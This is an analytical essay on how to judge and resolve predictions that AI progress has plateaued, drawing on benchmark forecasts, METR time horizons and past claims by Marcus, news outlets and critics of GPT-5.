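Doubling the deadline from 12 months to 24 adds only four months to the average wait, since most false claims fail early under either deadline. The delay mainly affects sceptics who are right, who have to wait the full extra year. A third year removes most of the remaining errors, but few are left by then, and the benchmarks have another year to saturate or change. For a bet on the state of AI, two years is a good compromise under these assumptions. Six months is too short, because a ruling for the plateau would be only slightly more likely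 to be right than wrong.

### Strict and loose definitions of a breakthrough

Under a stricter definition, breakthroughs are rarer, so a period without one is weaker evidence of a plateau. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind today's language models: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design that language models use) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The three discoveries after deep learning came within 14 years, an average of one every 56 months.

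By that standard, the median false plateau claim would take more than three years to disprove. The gaps between listed advances have shrunk from seven years to five to two, so the average may overstate the next one. The list also depends on hindsight, since a judge in 2017 would have had to decide whether a new network design was as significant as deep learning.

A loose definition causes the opposite problem. Suppose any new benchmark record counts, however small, and records come every two months while AI is progressing. During a plateau, lucky scores or trivial improvements might still set one record a year on average. A true plateau claim would then have an e^(−1), or 37%, chance of going a year without being wrongly refuted.

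| What counts | Average gap if progress continues | Median life of a false claim | Silence needed for 95% | Wrong rulings for the plateau at 12 months | True claims refuted within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark discovery | 56 months | 39 months | Almost 18 years | 65% | None |
| Clear leap | 6 months | 4 months | 23 months | 24% | None |
| Any new record | 2 months | 6 weeks | 9 months | 2% | 63% |

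Under the loose definition, which counts any new record as significant progress, very few plateau predictions are wrongly confirmed, but only because so few are confirmed at all. Someone betting against a plateau could win most of the time even if AI had stalled. Requiring a new record to beat the old one by more than the measurement error excludes records set by luck, but it also makes the prediction take longer to resolve.

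### How often breakthroughs have come

One possible standard for the middle row of the table is a doubling of the best time horizon on METR's tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives the doubling time as about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. A gap of six months therefore matches the pace of 2024. More recently, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, put the doubling time at three to four months since 2024. With a gap of three and a half months, a year without a doubling would raise the probability of a plateau from 30% to 93%.

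Past gaps are a useful guide only if the pace of progress holds, and forecasters have often misjudged that pace. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

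Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

The largest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd says it happened in September 2026, and he had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Williams adds that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning math olympiad gold by 2025.

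Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, but he now argues that on a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Another group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

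| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
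| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Public concern and SWE-bench Verified scores both rose more slowly than expected. Forecasters had expected fast gains on SWE-bench Verified because companies trained hard for the test and scores usually rise quickly once they start to improve. Epoch AI's reviewer found the shortfall puzzling because probably only 5–10% of the test was affected by flawed questions, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. The reviewer had also expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% in 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable.

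A bet that no model would pass 85% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have won, even though scores on the other four benchmarks rose steeply that year. A plateau prediction based on a single benchmark can therefore come true when AI progress hasn't plateaued. It is safer to use several benchmarks and to count a breakthrough on any of them only if it exceeds a margin fixed in advance.

The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's forecasters were unusually bullish and looked only a year ahead, while Todd's comparison includes the public and extends to 2030 and beyond. The ten forecasts that were too low mostly concern the same burst of progress. A forecaster who missed that burst would get them all wrong, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence of bias. If progress slowed again in 2027, many of the same people could turn out to be too optimistic.

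Some things changed slowly even during the burst. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. He adds that his own guess of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Forecasters who set the arrival rate of significant advances too low will expect a false plateau claim to last longer than it does, and will take too long to recognize a real plateau. Anyone who projects the pace of 2026 indefinitely may set the rate too high and mistake a few ordinary quiet months for the end of progress.

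### Testing, publication and dispute

The calculations so far treat a breakthrough as public knowledge on the day it happens. In practice, somebody has to test the model, publish the result and deal with objections. If that takes three months, then after a year without a published breakthrough the forecaster has evidence about only nine months of releases, and the probability of a plateau is 66% instead of 76%. The delay also raises the median time a false claim lasts from four months to seven.

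Resolution criteria can allow time for models to be tested after release. Manifold's *How autonomous will AI be in February* covered models released by February 2026 but used the highest score METR had published by 30 April. A two-month gap would not always be enough, since METR took eleven weeks to publish its result for Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI's review ran into several other problems that delay a ruling or change it:

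- After publication, Epoch AI raised the best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The test's makers had also changed most of its tasks during the year, and about a tenth of the tasks depended on live websites.
- OpenAI's own test gave o3 about 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's gave it 18.7%. A bet with a threshold of 20% would have turned on whose number counted.
- The winning RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better.
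- One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question had no answer.

When a prediction depends on a proof, the wording of its criterion can change the resolution date by years. In September 2026, AI appeared to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and according to Williams, a computer had checked the proof. Yet Todd wrote in October that formal validation could take several years. A bet on a computer-checked proof could have paid out in September, while one that required mathematicians' formal acceptance might still be open in 2029.

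### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The best-known plateau claim is from Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. Marcus cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 became more fluent but improved little in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. He also described a contest at the dungeon game NetHack, where a program built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He argued that AI would need to combine deep learning with symbolic methods.

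The essay's text is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and he gave no date, measure or threshold. If the title meant that progress was about to stop, GPT-4 showed it was wrong a year later. But Marcus said in an interview with Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and whether larger models alone can reach human-level AI is still unsettled.

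He made the case that events had proved him right in early 2025. Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, cited five developments:

- Several industry leaders now agreed that adding data and computing power would not be enough by itself.
- DeepSeek had trained its R1 model with rule-based rewards, which he counted as a step towards the hybrid systems he favoured.
- There had been only one more leap across the board, GPT-4.
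- Models still invented facts and reasoned badly.
- Rivals had caught up with one another and were cutting prices.

The first point is the strongest, because companies did turn to a new technique and the essay had argued that they would need one. The second is a stretch, because R1's rules only checked some of its answers during training, and the model was still a neural network. The third can't count for or against Marcus, because he says he was "agnostic" in 2022 about how many leaps remained, so any number would fit his claim. He also conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research would work.

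Marcus's definition of hitting a wall shifted again when GPT-5 came out. In *GPT-5*, posted on 9 August, Marcus (2025) complained that the model still broke the rules of chess and misread images. He wrote that hitting a wall means "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." Almost any technology fits that description at any time. He could have made the claim testable by naming the dimensions, for instance by predicting that no model before 2028 would play 100 games of chess without an illegal move.

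Marcus does better when he adds dates, because other people can then check his predictions. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true, including that AGI would not arrive and that agents would remain unreliable. Predictions that nothing dramatic will happen within a year tend to come true, so the score is weak evidence for his view of scaling. In the same post, he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and said he expected to be less accurate in the coming year. One of his judgements from 2025 has already proved wrong. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the coming advances in mathematics that July, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

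### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 three news organisations reported trouble inside the leading AI companies, and Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects their stories. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on its predecessor by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Bloomberg reported disappointments at Google and Anthropic too.

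Bloomberg's article, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, made claims about particular models and one method of training. It reported that Orion did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older Opus, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and outsiders could then see that it was a modest step.

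Other writers drew broader conclusions from the reports. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024) suggested that some progress might slow in the coming months. Erik Hoel went further in The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, inferring that "baseline intelligence" was probably levelling off. He stated in the subtitle that search is not the same as intelligence, which gave him a reason to discount models that reason for longer. A "GPT-5 level" is also not a fixed standard, because OpenAI could give any model that name.

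Evidence against the broad version appeared five weeks after the Bloomberg report. On 19 December, BNN Bloomberg's *AI giants seek new tactics now that low-hanging fruit is gone* (2024) was still describing the stumbling blocks. The next day OpenAI announced o3, which raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. A bet restricted to public models would have stayed open for another four months, because OpenAI did not release o3 until April.

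Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had answered the November stories with "There is no wall". His statement was no easier to test than the claims he was denying. Sutskever could be right that pre-training had levelled off while Altman was right that AI would keep improving, and that is roughly what happened.

### The reaction to GPT-5

Within two weeks of GPT-5's release in August 2025, several publications had asked whether progress was over. The subheading of The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) called GPT-5 the latest product to suggest that progress on language models had "stalled". Newport, who wrote the article, asked on his blog whether current AI was about as good as it would get "for a while". He noted that over 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. He also quoted Marcus, who had not heard many companies say that 2025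 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that the critics had compared GPT-4 with much older models but were comparing GPT-5 with rivals released in the previous few months. New Scientist had based its story of a slowdown partly on MMLU, where GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. But MMLU was nearly saturated by then. On SWE-bench Verified, which still had room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

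Obsolete concedes too much to the critics when it describes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a relative slowdown. It gives time horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so the first step was a 33-fold increase and the second 27-fold. But the first step took 34 months and the second took 29, so the doubling time fell slightly, from 6.7 months to 6.1.

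On 20 August, Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate but had involved no very large jump. He had hoped for a clearer signal, and had thought that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by then. Someone waiting for a jump could therefore call the summer a disappointment even if the trend had sped up.

A judge who has to rule on what experts think also can't rely on press coverage. According to *Obsolete*, a Financial Times article about a possible wall in AI progress quoted Miles Brundage on practical uses of AI but left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper changed the article after he objected.

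### One rule for three claims

None of these three claims named a measure, a threshold or a date, so strictly speaking none can be resolved. The table shows how long each would have lasted under a common rule, which ends a claim when a model first doubles the best time horizon at the time the claim was made.

| Claim | Best horizon at the time | First model to double it | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
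| Marcus's essay, March 2022 | 36 seconds at most | GPT-4, March 2023 | At most 12 months |
| Reports on scaling, November 2024 | 29 minutes | o3, April 2025 | 5 months |
| Reaction to GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.5 months |

These waits are close to what the model predicts for false claims when a breakthrough arrives every six months. METR published its result for Opus 4.5 on 19 December, which added almost a month to the last wait.

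The comparison is partly unfair because nobody could have agreed to this rule when the first two claims were made. METR did not introduce time horizons until March 2025. The rule also tests only whether progress had stopped. Testing Newport's complaint that models were not becoming much more useful would require evidence from people who use them, and Marcus would not accept success at software tasks as proof of reliable reasoning.

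### Predictions withdrawn and predictions still open

Some authors changed their minds without waiting for a deadline. In June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, saw only marginal improvements since GPT-4. By January 2025 he had withdrawn that view, writing in *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever?* that "I now think I was wrong". He now believed that AI was advancing quickly in technical fields where most users would not notice. His June statement had no threshold either, so he could have defended it by arguing about the word "marginal".

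A plateau prediction is easier to settle when it includes a number. One forecaster bet that METR's time horizons would level off before eight hours, and conceded in early 2026 after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Results on individual tasks were consistent with that estimate. Cotra reports that METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

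*AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* argues that language models will level off before they can transform the world, and that AI is dangerous anyway because other methods could do so. In a June 2026 update, the author stood by this argument but regretted calling it a "plateau". The argument is about a ceiling on what language models can do, and doesn't require progress to halt.

*A Bear Case* also concerns a ceiling, and it has no deadline, since its author wrote "I don't know the timings".

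*My AI Predictions for 2027* has a deadline of the end of 2027. It predicts that AI will still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". The proofs of 2026 seem to refute this more than a year early, unless the author considers mathematics a separate case or the proofs lucky. It also predicts that people will broadly acknowledge that language models are levelling off. This depends on opinion, which could change before the models level off or long afterwards. A poll would settle it if the author and a critic chose the respondents and the question before December 2027.
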